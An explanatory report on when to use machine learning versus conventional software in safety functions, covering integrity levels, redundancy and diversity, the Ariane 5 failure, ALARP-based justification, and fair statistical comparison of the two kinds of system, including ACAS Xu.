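# Choosing Between Machine Learning and Conventional Software in Safety Functions, and Using Several Algorithms for Redundancy

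## Safety functions, learned software and redundancy

Engineers have relied on software for safety functions for decades. A safety function is something a system must do to prevent or limit harm, such as opening a relief valve before a vessel bursts or keeping two trains off the same stretch of track. Most of this software is conventional, which means that developers or their tools wrote down its behaviour, and developers can trace that behaviour to a requirement. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the outputs fit the examples. The resulting learned component can do things that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as picking out a person in a camera image.

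Anyone assessing a system with a learned component has to determine whether the system needs that component and what prevents harm when the component is wrong. The usual safeguard is redundancy, which means having more than one part that can perform the function. Redundancy has long protected systems against hardware wear, but it may provide no protection against design mistakes. A trained model's errors are more like design mistakes than wear.

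### Demands, failure probabilities and integrity levels

A driverless vehicle, for example, must stop for obstacles. A learned component identifies what is in the camera images, and conventional software calculates the stopping distance and applies the brakes. A demand on the safety function occurs each time something blocks the road and the vehicle has to brake. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails on a demand drawn from real use. An error rate from a test set with too few night scenes does not measure this probability. An error rate per image does not measure it either, because the vehicle sees an obstacle in many frames as it approaches and can miss it in some of them and still stop in time.

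To argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a stated use in a stated environment. That environment is called the operational design domain, for instance motorways by day in dry weather. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the method. Every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the two. For example, the claim that the vehicle stops for pedestrians would rest on narrower claims about detection, braking and the limits of the domain, each with its own tests or analysis.

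How reliable a safety function must be depends on the risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, which has sector versions for machinery, process plant and nuclear power. The IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) explains that a hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and a risk assessment determines how likely it must be to succeed, which is called its safety integrity. In one of the IEC's examples, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and must cut the risk by a factor of 150.

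The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A level applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake, not to any one component. The bands per demand below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop document from an industry group. The hourly bands come from a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
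|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that a human operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action in one of every ten demands, or one in a hundred at best.

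The table has an hourly column because the per-demand bands apply only to functions that rarely act. HSE sets the limit at one demand a year. A shutdown valve may stay below that, but a vehicle in traffic exceeds it on its first day. Suppose the vehicle meets ten demands an hour and fails on one in 10,000. On the per-demand bands, that is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But it amounts to one failure every thousand hours, and if every failure is dangerous, that rate is a hundred times too high for even SIL 1. To reach SIL 3 at ten demands an hour, the function would have to fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred million. The probability per demand is still more useful for thinking about redundancy, which depends on whether two parts fail on the same occasion.

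### How engineers assure conventional software

No one can observe a hundred million demands before a product goes on sale, so conventional practice relies on how developers build the software. For example, NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires the project manager to keep a record for the most critical classes of software. The record must link higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to design components, and design components to code. It must also link the software requirements to the tests or analyses that verify them, the hazards they address, and any defects found.

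An assessor can follow the links in both directions. Starting from a requirement such as "command full braking when an object is inside the stopping distance", they can find the module that computes the distance, the code that implements it and the test that exercises it. If any of these is missing from the record, someone has overlooked it. Each piece of code should also trace back to a requirement, and the team must justify or remove any code that doesn't. When a requirement changes, the team can use the links to find the designs, code and tests that the change affects.

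Even here, traceability has a limit, because it ties code to a specification that may be wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates whether a system conforms to its specification from whether the specification is faithful to the need in the world, and regards the second as particularly hard to establish because people are bad at writing requirements down in full. Shaw also observes that developers validate data less often than code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file of flawed configuration data that disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. The code that read the file had passed validation months before.

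### Why the chain breaks when behaviour comes from data

A learned component's behaviour depends almost entirely on its data. The fullest account of the consequences is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

The first difficulty is specifying the requirement. An instrument can measure a pressure of 2.6 bar, but "a person in the image" has no such definition. Developers therefore state the requirement at a high level and supply examples, so the training data becomes the real specification. Adelard points out that if developers could state the right output for every input, they could probably do the job without machine learning. The National Academies add that this specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on an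 assumption of smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the model's behavior should lie between their labels. Models can break that assumption in odd ways. For example, one system that appeared to tell bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background.

The middle of the chain is missing too. A developer can find the line of braking code that compares distance with speed, but no weight in a neural network corresponds to "person", or to any line of a requirements document, in a way that a reviewer could check. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what aviation certification can teach AI governance, describes this gap by comparison with DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as the lack of a low-level design between the requirements and the weights. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input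 (language models that pick words at random are an exception), so the paper is too broad in treating neural networks as non-deterministic. The relation between the requirement and the behaviour is statistical, because training makes the required behaviour likely but does not guarantee it.

Adelard argues that testing cannot fill the gap. When conventional software passes a test on one input, the tester can often infer that it will handle similar inputs correctly, because the code treats them alike. A trained model's output may change sharply between two nearly identical images, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the other. Trained models are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a wrong comparison in conventional code can change it and retest whatever depends on it. If a model misses cyclists at dusk, the developer adds images and retrains it, which alters its behaviour on every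 input, including those it previously handled correctly.

Some conventional assurance methods still apply to learned software. The program that executes the network is ordinary code, so engineers can analyse it for run-time errors. They can also keep exact records of the data, training settings and model version. These measures show that the vehicle runs the model its developers intended to install, but not that the model can recognise a pedestrian.

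### Random and systematic failure

If assessors cannot show that a learned component is free of error, designers can add a second component that can still stop the vehicle. How much this helps depends on why the first component fails.

A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a valve sticking or a circuit burning out. Engineers can't predict when one will happen, but they can predict the rate and so calculate how much a spare improves reliability. The 61508 Association works through a shutdown system with two identical valve assemblies, either of which can do the job. Under its failure rates and formulas, one assembly tested once a year would fail on roughly one demand in 105. If two assemblies failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in 8,000. The Association's figure for the pair is about one in 950, because it assumes that 10% of failures strike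 both assemblies from a shared cause. Such common-cause failures account for about nine tenths of the remaining risk. The second assembly still makes the subsystem about nine times as reliable.

A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification, design, code or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. IEC's overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plant and machinery, in which the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in another 15%. These shares are rough because the sample is small and contains only systems that had already gone wrong. They fit IEC's account that designers in the 1970s worried mostly about random hardware failure and had to turn to systematic failure as systems grew more complex.

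Systematic failures can still have a probability. A software fault causes a failure every time, but only on the inputs that trigger it, so the probability of failure depends on how often those inputs occur. Adelard takes the same view of learned components. Their errors are systematic in principle, but nobody can map the inputs that cause them, so in practice it makes sense to treat the errors as random. This is a sound way to describe one model, but it becomes dangerous when an engineer adds a second copy of the model and multiplies the two probabilities, as if the copies failed independently like valves.

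### The loss of Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measured the launcher's attitude and motion for the on-board computer. One was active and the other was ready to take over at once. Their hardware and software were identical, and the software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

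The sequence began in a routine that aligns the units before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which had been useful once, in 1989. This served no purpose on Ariane 5. During the flight, the routine failed to convert a value related to horizontal motion from a floating-point number to an integer. Developers had earlier identified seven variables that carried this risk, but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed, wrongly for this variable, that the values could not grow too large. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error.

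Shutting down a unit with a broken circuit makes sense when a healthy spare can take over. Here, the spare was running the same program on the same flight, so the standby unit stopped first, the active unit followed almost at once, and the on-board computer had nothing to switch to. The design had switched off what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures.

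Ariane also shows the limits of relying on requirements and tests. The supplier had followed its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it, so no one tested the units against that trajectory. The system simulations used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Because the software was conventional, investigators could fully diagnose the failure. Within weeks they had reproduced it in simulation and found the unprotected conversion in the code. A crash caused by a trained model may not be traceable to a specific line of code.

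### Copies of a trained model, and diversity

Suppose the developers of the driverless vehicle install a second computer with a second copy of the same trained model. If the first computer burns out, the second can still stop the vehicle. But suppose the training data contained no one lying in the road, and the model mistakes such a person for a shadow. Both copies have the same weights, so they make the same mistake when given the same image. If the model fails on one demand in 1,000, the pair also fails on one in 1,000. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would put the pair's failure rate at one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

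Giving each copy of the model its own camera helps only a little. Two cameras a metre apart produce slightly different images, so in a borderline case one copy may detect what the other misses. Separate cameras offer little help with a kind of obstacle that the model never learned. Similarly, the two inertial units on Ariane took separate measurements, but of the same flight.

The remedy is diversity, which means making redundant parts different so that they are likely to fail on different demands. HSE's guidance likewise treats redundancy as protection against random failures, while protecting against systematic failures requires a well-managed development process, independence and diversity, which can extend to the technology, manufacturer or software. In the vehicle, a second channel (a complete path from sensor input to safety output) might use radar and a conventional program that brakes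 for any solid object ahead. The program does not distinguish people from other objects, so it cannot mistake a person for a shadow, and the radar may still work in fog that obscures the camera's view. Engineers can also use the simpler part only to check or limit what the learned component does, in which case it is a guard.

Diversity is a matter of degree. Suppose either of two channels can apply the brakes, and each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. The system always stops if the channels never fail together, fails on one demand in a million if their failures are independent, and fails on one in 1,000 if they fail on exactly the same demands. Different code alone does not show where in that range a pair lies. Two Ariane teams working separately from the same specification would both have lacked the trajectory and had the instruction to shut down on an error. Experiments with independently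 written programs have found more coincident failures, in which several versions fail on the same demand, than independence would predict. Estimating the probability that both channels fail together therefore requires evidence beyond that for each channel.

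## Making the case for machine learning over conventional software

Before designers decide how to combine the parts of a redundant system, they have to decide whether any of those parts should use machine learning. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. If a conventional program would make a plant safer than a trained model at a similar cost, an operator who installs the model has failed to remove a risk that they reasonably could have. The same test can also favour the model, if the model would make the plant safer.

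Showing that a risk is ALARP means comparing options. The remaining risk must also be below a tolerable limit, whatever the alternatives are. A developer can meet one condition without meeting the other, and many poor arguments for machine learning rest on confusing the two.

### The preference for simple technology

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC), applies an existing engineering rule to AI. The rule is that engineers should use the most appropriate technology for the application and keep it as simple as possible, so that they can analyse how it fails and few kinds of failure remain unknown. The paper does not have the status of requirements or guidance. A learned component can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Adding one to a straightforward job makes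 the system harder to assess and may bring no benefit, so the regulators accept that AI may be the wrong choice.

Software is simple in the sense used here if people can understand how it might fail, and conventional software is not always simple in this way. No one could predict what a conventional vision program with ten thousand handwritten rules about edges and colours would do with an unusual image. A learned decision tree with four branches would be much easier to check. Adelard notes that people can understand decision trees better than most models, though the trees may perform less well.

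The rule also applies to the system as a whole. The regulators suggest that many applications should combine AI with the simplest possible technology that can stop its unknown failures from causing harm. How much this matters depends on what a failure would do and whether anyone can check the output first. Engineers who use a model to help design a safety system have time to verify its suggestions. There may be no time to do so when a model controls or protects a reactor, so either the model has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failures. The regulators expect some uses to be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so severe. In others, failure may be tolerable, particularly if the safety benefit demonstrably outweighs the risk.

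### A procedure for choosing

An assessor can apply this reasoning in five steps.

1. State the function as a harm to prevent, without naming a technology. "Recognise people in the camera image" already assumes a camera and a classifier, while "do not hit anyone" leaves other designs open. The statement should also cover how often demands arise, how fast the system must respond and how reliable it must be.
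2. Ask whether anyone can specify the correct output for every input. If a simple algorithm can determine it, Adelard considers conventional software or hardware the likelier choice. Often only part of a function resists specification. The National Academies point out that engineers can build a vehicle's planning and control modules with or without machine learning, so a need for learned perception does not justify learned braking.
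3. Name the best conventional alternative, and consider leaving the task to people. The alternative may be a change to the surroundings, such as a fence. It should also be up to date, since language models have made conventional code cheaper to write and verify.
4. List the risks that each option removes and the risks that it adds, over the whole life of the system.
5. Decide, and record the reasons. Reject any option whose remaining risk is intolerable, then choose the safest of the others unless its extra cost is grossly out of proportion to the extra safety.

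The fourth step takes the most work because some risks are indirect. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a model that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies tasks that the operator could cut. The model does not control anything, but a turbine that gets less maintenance may have more unexpected shutdowns. These shutdowns may trip the reactor, and every trip places a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

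The fourth step is also hard to quantify. Tests on realistic demands can put an upper limit on an AI component's failure probability, but seldom a low enough one for a function that must be highly reliable. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify this probability for an AI component within a system, which is too strong if taken literally. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) warns that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives, because AI is relatively new. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone applies to use it. This one covered AI for inspecting welds and managing nuclear waste.

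The comparison therefore often produces a range of estimates for each option. The choice is easy if the pessimistic estimate for the model is better than the optimistic estimate for the conventional option. If the ranges overlap, the developer needs more evidence or a design that limits the harm the model can do.

### Three kinds of benefit

Adelard divides the possible benefits of machine learning into new functions, better performance and automation. An assessor needs to know which of these a developer is claiming, because each requires different evidence.

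The new functions that machine learning makes possible offer the greatest benefits but are the hardest to assure. Examples include predicting equipment failures from large sets of plant data and running a fleet of driverless vehicles too large to staff with human drivers. Because nothing else can do these jobs, there is no fallback when the model fails, and neither operators nor conventional monitors may be able to detect the failure. Engineers can restrict the model to outputs known to be safe, but this may remove much of the benefit. Some of these benefits also depend on failures being independent. For example, replacing one large vehicle with ten small driverless ones makes a single crash less serious, but if all ten run the same model, one unfamiliar kind of obstacle can cause every vehicle that meets it to fail.

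If a conventional system demonstrably does the task well enough, Adelard expects developers to have difficulty showing that replacing it with a machine learning model would reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The model is unlikely to do better on every input, and a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to justify new kinds of failure on others. Optimisation is a more promising use. For example, a model might adjust control settings to keep temperatures steady while a plant changes power, within limits that engineers have shown to be safe. A model might also detect a developing fault earlier than a conventional alarm and so reduce the strain on protection systems, but it could cancel out that benefit by shutting down the plant without cause. If a working conventional system exists, engineers can keep it as a backup.

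Automation can reduce risk even if the model is no better than the person it replaces, because that person no longer has to stand next to the hazard. A developer who makes this argument has to show what happens when the model fails and what recovery involves. If a robot drops a container in a radioactive cell and someone has to go in to retrieve it, that person may receive more radiation than they would have from the routine work.

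A model can also work alongside a person and raise an alert when the two disagree, which may help with monotonous work. Adelard expects the operator to make the final decision in these cases. But operators may ignore a model they distrust, or depend on one they trust until they lose the skill to do the job themselves.

### Three claims about failure

Whatever the benefit, the model will sometimes be wrong. Adelard identifies three top-level claims that a safety case can make about this:

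- The system tolerates the failure, because a wrong output cannot lead to a hazard.
- The failure could lead to a hazard, but other parts of the system, or people, prevent it.
- The failure could lead to a hazard, but using the model prevents or reduces more significant risks.

A developer can make different claims about different hazards in the same system.

Engineers can show in several ways that a system tolerates failure of its machine learning model. The model may have no safety role. It may be separate from the safety function, like a program that looks for trends in plant logs, although an operator who acts on those trends can link the program back to the safety function. Or engineers may be able to show that every possible output is safe, perhaps because conventional software limits the output or a valve can physically open only so far. If the model sets several values at once, every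 combination must be safe.

Safe outputs alone do not justify using a model, as Adelard illustrates with a random number generator. Suppose a model chooses a temperature setting for a process, and conventional software keeps that setting between 280 and 300 °C. If every setting in that range is safe, a random number generator picking from the same range would be safe too. The limits would show that the risk is tolerable for any component, so they cannot show that the model is better than the alternatives. To meet ALARP, the developer still has to show that the model controls the process better than a conventional controller would, and by enough to outweigh the complications of using it.

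For any safety case, an assessor can imagine replacing the model with a random number generator and check which statements remain true. Those statements may be good evidence that the system is safe, but they are not reasons to choose the model.

The claim that something else will catch the failure is weak for a different reason, which is that a conventional monitor usually cannot determine the correct output. It therefore checks a weaker condition, such as whether the output is within safe limits, and misses errors inside those limits. The exception is a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Suppose a model proposes a hundred designs for a part, and conventional analysis rejects 99 of them. Adelard grants that a very high failure rate may be acceptable here, because the user needs only one good design. A random number generator would be just as safe with the same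 check, but it would almost never find a design worth keeping, so the developer can easily show what the model contributes.

The claim that the model prevents greater harm is the most demanding, because the developer concedes that some failures will get through. The argument then depends entirely on comparing risks, including a failure rate that may be very uncertain.

### Applying the procedure to a pressure trip

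In the IEC's pressure vessel example, a valve must open within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar and cut the risk by a factor of 150. The correct output is easy to specify because the valve should open whenever the pressure reaches the limit. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give a similar example of automation by fixed rules, a reactor protection system that acts when a measurement exceeds a defined limit.

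A pressure switch or a few lines of code can do this job, but a person isn't reliable enough, even with more than 2 seconds to respond. Cutting the risk by a factor of 150 means failing on no more than one demand in 150, and HSE assumes that an operator fails on one in 100 even in the best case.

A model trained to imitate the switch could at best match it, and would add unfamiliar ways to fail. That risk brings no benefit, so the developer should use the switch. A developer might propose a different function for the model, such as predicting from recent trends that the pressure is about to reach the limit. This could prevent some demands on the valve, but it would need its own justification, and the fixed trip should remain in place whatever the model predicts.

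### Applying the procedure to people in camera images

A driverless vehicle's safety function is to avoid hitting people. Developers cannot write a conventional program that recognises people in images, because no one can specify what counts as a person in an image. There may still be a conventional way to avoid hitting them.

Whether machine learning is justified depends on where the vehicle works. In a warehouse, the operator could fence off the vehicle's lane or fit a laser scanner that stops the vehicle when anything gets too close. Stopping for a stray box wastes a little time but hurts no one, so a learned detector would add risk for little safety benefit. On a public road, the operator cannot fence off all the pedestrians, and a vehicle that brakes hard for every plastic bag may cause a rear-end collision. The vehicle should also slow down for a child at the kerb but not for every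 lamp post, and a rule based on distance cannot tell them apart. The main alternative to machine learning on the road is a human driver, who also makes mistakes.

The case for learned perception is therefore much stronger on the road, but it does not justify using a learned component alone. The National Academies found that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. The developer could keep conventional software in control of braking, add the radar channel described earlier, and claim that the radar channel catches some of the model's failures. For the remaining failures, the developer would have to show that the vehicle causes less harm overall than a human driver.

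### Applying the procedure to a glove-box robot

A glove box is a sealed cabinet with long gloves built into its wall, so a worker can handle radioactive material inside. Mulvana (2024) describes a robotic version with AI that would help prepare and process nuclear material. It is meant to address a shortage of highly skilled operators and a growing stock of material, and to make the work safer and continuous. The handling is also hard to specify in advance. Dennis (2023), in a safety case for a hypothetical AI robot on a British nuclear site, observes that traditional, verifiable robots cannot do many of the tasks the industry wants them to do.

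CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use a glove box as an example of where the benefit of AI may outweigh the risk of failure. The risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid, but the regulators still advise designers to plan for recovery.

That comparison leaves out an important alternative, a mechanical arm that a person steers from a safe distance. The arm also keeps workers away from the radiation, and it needs no learned component. The table uses invented figures to show how including the arm affects the argument. Doses are in millisieverts per year, summed over all workers, and each visit to clear a jam or retrieve a dropped item adds 0.5 millisieverts.

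| Option | Dose from routine work | Dose from recovery visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using gloves | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Arm steered by a person | 2 | 1 (two visits) | 3 |
| Robot with a learned component | 2 | 3 (six visits) | 5 |

The robot avoids three quarters of the dose that workers using gloves would receive. It would lose this advantage entirely if it needed 36 recovery visits a year instead of six. Compared with the steered arm, the robot increases the dose by 2 millisieverts, so on these figures the safety benefit comes from the arm rather than the learning.

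The developer would then need another reason to use the learned component, and the shortage of operators may be one. A steered arm still needs a skilled operator. A robot that works without one might process old material sooner, so the material would spend less time in ageing buildings. The developer can estimate this safety benefit and compare it with the extra dose.

The list of added risks can be long. ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes an earlier sandbox, held in 2023, in which British regulators, companies and researchers discussed a robotic glove box. Participants asked whether the arms could push hard enough to break the box and whether the robot had a safe state. They also asked whether the robot might change the form of the material or introduce substances that make a nuclear chain reaction more likely,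 and how to decontaminate and dispose of the robot. Some of these risks apply equally to a steered arm, so they should not count against the learned component alone.

Participants listed among the key evidence a comparison of options to justify using AI. They also suggested introducing the robot in stages. The model would first learn from an operator, then work under an operator's supervision, and finally work autonomously within limits that do not depend on AI.

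### The cost of refusing a better model

A serious objection to preferring simple technology is that it may lead a cautious regulator or designer to refuse a model that would have saved lives overall. Investigators can trace a death caused by a learned component to the decision to install it, but when a conventional system causes a death that a learned component would have prevented, people may not notice that anyone made a decision.

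Suppose a conventional braking system fails to stop for 100 of every 1,000 people who step in front of a vehicle. A learned system fails to stop for 20, but its false alarms cause crashes that injure another 5. If each failure to stop injures one person, using the conventional system causes 75 more injuries.

ALARP requires a designer to take those 75 people into account. If the learned system is safer, the designer should use it unless the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The simplicity rule does not forbid this, because it favours the simplest technology that suits the application, and a system that hits five times as many people may not suit it. A blanket refusal to use machine learning would therefore conflict with the regulators' own principles.

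But the objection assumes that the learned system really is better. The figure of 20 failures would probably come from tests, and the true figure could be much higher if those tests included too few night scenes. Above 95 failures, the learned system would injure more people than the conventional one. The conventional figure could also be wrong, but engineers can analyse why that system fails and may have years of experience with it. This difference in uncertainty makes the preference for simplicity reasonable, but the preference should weaken as evidence accumulates, for example from testing both systems on the same demands.

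Designers can also get some of the benefit while they collect the evidence. When the reliability of an AI component is very uncertain, ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls and relax those that experience shows are unnecessary. This may require a facility that the operator can adapt later. In the vehicle, the developer could keep the conventional system and let either system apply the brakes. The learned system could then add false alarms, but it could not prevent the conventional system from braking for someone.

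These measures do not fully answer the objection. Sometimes no one can safely try a model on a small scale, and sometimes delay is dangerous, as when waste sits in a deteriorating building. Assessors who reject a model should therefore estimate the harm of doing without it, as developers should estimate the harm of using a model they propose.

### Signs of a weak justification

The most obvious sign of a weak case for machine learning is that it leaves out the conventional alternative. The first key finding listed by ONR and the Environment Agency is that developers should clearly state the benefits of AI and compare them with those of traditional technologies. A weak alternative is harder to spot. A developer might compare a new model with a conventional program that no one has updated for ten years, or compare a robot with manual work and leave out the arm steered by an operator. One useful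 check is to ask whether someone who favoured the conventional option would have chosen that version of it.

A lower average failure rate can hide a higher risk in some conditions. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 demands on a vehicle's brakes occur by day and 50 at night. A conventional system fails on 2% of both, or 20 demands in all. A learned system fails on 0.5% by day and 10% at night, or about 10 demands in all. The total is halved, but a pedestrian at night is five times as likely to be hit. This pattern is plausible because machine learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones, as the National Academies explain. The developer might solve the problem by using the learned system only by day, but would first need to compare the day and night failure rates separately to find it.

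Some justifications for machine learning are based on savings rather than safety. In the 2026 sandbox, ONR and its partners considered a model that would inspect X-ray images of welds, with an estimated benefit of about £20 million for a typical new nuclear project. They also considered a model that would help to sort radioactive waste. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority says this technology could save more than £400 million, and also expects it to make sorting more accurate and people safer. A safety case would need to prove the claims about accuracy and safety.

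The existing manual process for the waste is hard to improve on. Careful inspection combined with gamma-ray checks currently puts no items in the wrong category, while the model detects about 80% of the items it looks for. The two figures measure different things, and a conventional gamma detector would check the items the model identifies, but the developer would still have to show what happens to the items the model misses.

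A safety case is also weak if it relies on a person to catch the model's mistakes without showing that the person can do so. Adelard warns that designers often add a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes responsibility for errors that may be impossible to spot. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that even a capable supervisor may stop checking a system that is usually right.

Finally, the comparison may leave out what happens after installation. A model can become less accurate as sensors degrade or the plant changes, and any retraining is likely to require complete revalidation. A developer who proposes a model for a plant with a 40-year life should include the cost and risk of retraining and revalidating it many times.

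## Testing the learned component against the conventional alternative

To compare the risks of a trained model and a conventional program, a developer has to know how often and in what situations each one fails. The usual way to find out is to run both on test cases. A few thousand cases may show which fails less often. Showing that either is reliable enough for a safety function is much harder and can take more cases than anyone can collect.

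### Setting up a fair comparison

A developer should test both options under the same conditions. If a conventional braking system is tested in winter and a learned one in summer, the weather could explain any difference in their results. Replaying sensor data from real journeys through both systems avoids this problem until one of them brakes. After that, the recording no longer matches what the vehicle's sensors would have picked up, so the developer needs a simulator or a test track to find out whether the vehicle would have stopped in time.

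The demands should also resemble real use. Developers often create a test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training. Adelard accepts this as evidence that the model fits the data, but points out that it cannot reveal a gap in the collection. For example, if no one filmed at night, neither the training set nor the test set contains night scenes.

The test set needs extra examples of rare and dangerous situations, because realistic proportions would include too few to measure failure rates reliably. The developer then has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in real use. Suppose half of the test demands occur at night, but only 5% of real ones do. A model that fails on 1% of demands by day and 5% at night will fail on 3% of the test demands, but on only 1.2% of real ones. The developer should report the day and night rates as well as the weighted average.

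Comparisons can easily favour the newer system, because its developers may spend months tuning it and leave the conventional program on its default settings. Developers should put similar effort into tuning both. The systems also need comparable alarm settings, since any detector will miss fewer people if it is set to brake on weaker evidence. One solution is to set both systems to the same rate of false alarms and then count the misses. The tuning has to use different data from the final test, because a system that developers have adjusted until it passes a particular test will probably do worse on the road than in the test.

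Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Adelard notes that for most image tasks a person has to supply or check the correct answer, which limits the size of the test. The people who do this should not know which system produced which output. They should also grade how serious each error is, because otherwise hitting a pedestrian at 60 km/h would count the same as stopping half a metre late for a bollard.

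### A worked example with 10,000 demands

Suppose a developer replays 10,000 demands through a conventional braking system and a learned one. The figures are invented.

| | Model succeeds | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional system succeeds | 9,910 | 30 | 9,940 |
| Conventional system fails | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 9,960 | 40 | 10,000 |

Replacing the conventional system with the model would fix 50 failures and introduce 30 new ones, a net reduction of 20.

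McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a difference like this could be chance. It ignores the 9,910 demands that both systems handled and the 10 that both missed, because these do not help to tell the systems apart. That leaves 80 demands on which only one system failed. If the two were equally reliable, each of the 80 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

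(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5

If the systems were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 40 (p ≈ 0.025). The model is probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 fewer failures per 10,000 demands.

The totals of 60 and 40 are not enough to calculate this result. If the systems had shared 35 failures instead of 10, the model would have fixed 25 and introduced 5. The difference would still be 20, but the statistic would be 13.3 and the p-value below 0.001. Developers should therefore keep the result of every demand for both systems.

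The calculation assumes the demands are independent. Fifty failures from one foggy afternoon are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50, so a developer with many demands from the same journey should analyse the results by journey.

McNemar's test also gives every failure the same weight, so the 30 new failures need their own hazard analysis. The 50 failures that the model fixes might be low-speed bumps into parked cars, while the 30 it introduces might involve people crossing the road at night. The vehicle would then kill more people even though it failed less often. The operator may also have taken precautions against the old failures, such as lowering the speed limit near posts that the conventional system tends to miss, but no one has taken precautions against the new ones.

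Analysts should check all 30 failures for a shared cause, estimate the harm from each, and determine whether anything else in the vehicle would have prevented it. These are only a sample of the model's failures, and the analysis applies only to the version tested, because a retrained model might handle all 30 and fail in other cases.

### Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

One of the most closely studied comparisons involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic uses seven quantities, including the distance and angle to another aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice, to select one of five actions: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers calculated a score for every action in advance and stored the scores in a table. Even after they reduced it by a factor of 180, the table took up more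 than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. Because the table lists a finite set of situations, they could check a network on all 120 million of them. Their first large network selected a different action from the table in about 2% of situations, or 2.4 million. A network trained to minimise squared error in the scores reproduced the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time, because a small error can reverse the order of two close scores. Adding a penalty aimed at such reversals raised this to 90–94%.

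Julian and colleagues also simulated flights with varied geometry and sensor noise, because a network's agreement with the table does not show how many collisions it would prevent. In 1.5 million encounters, the large network had 127 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, compared with 155 for the table, but took 50 times as long to compute its advice. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering part of the table, and compared these with an updated table in 10 million encounters.

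| System | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of small networks | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the training scores | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Final networks | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

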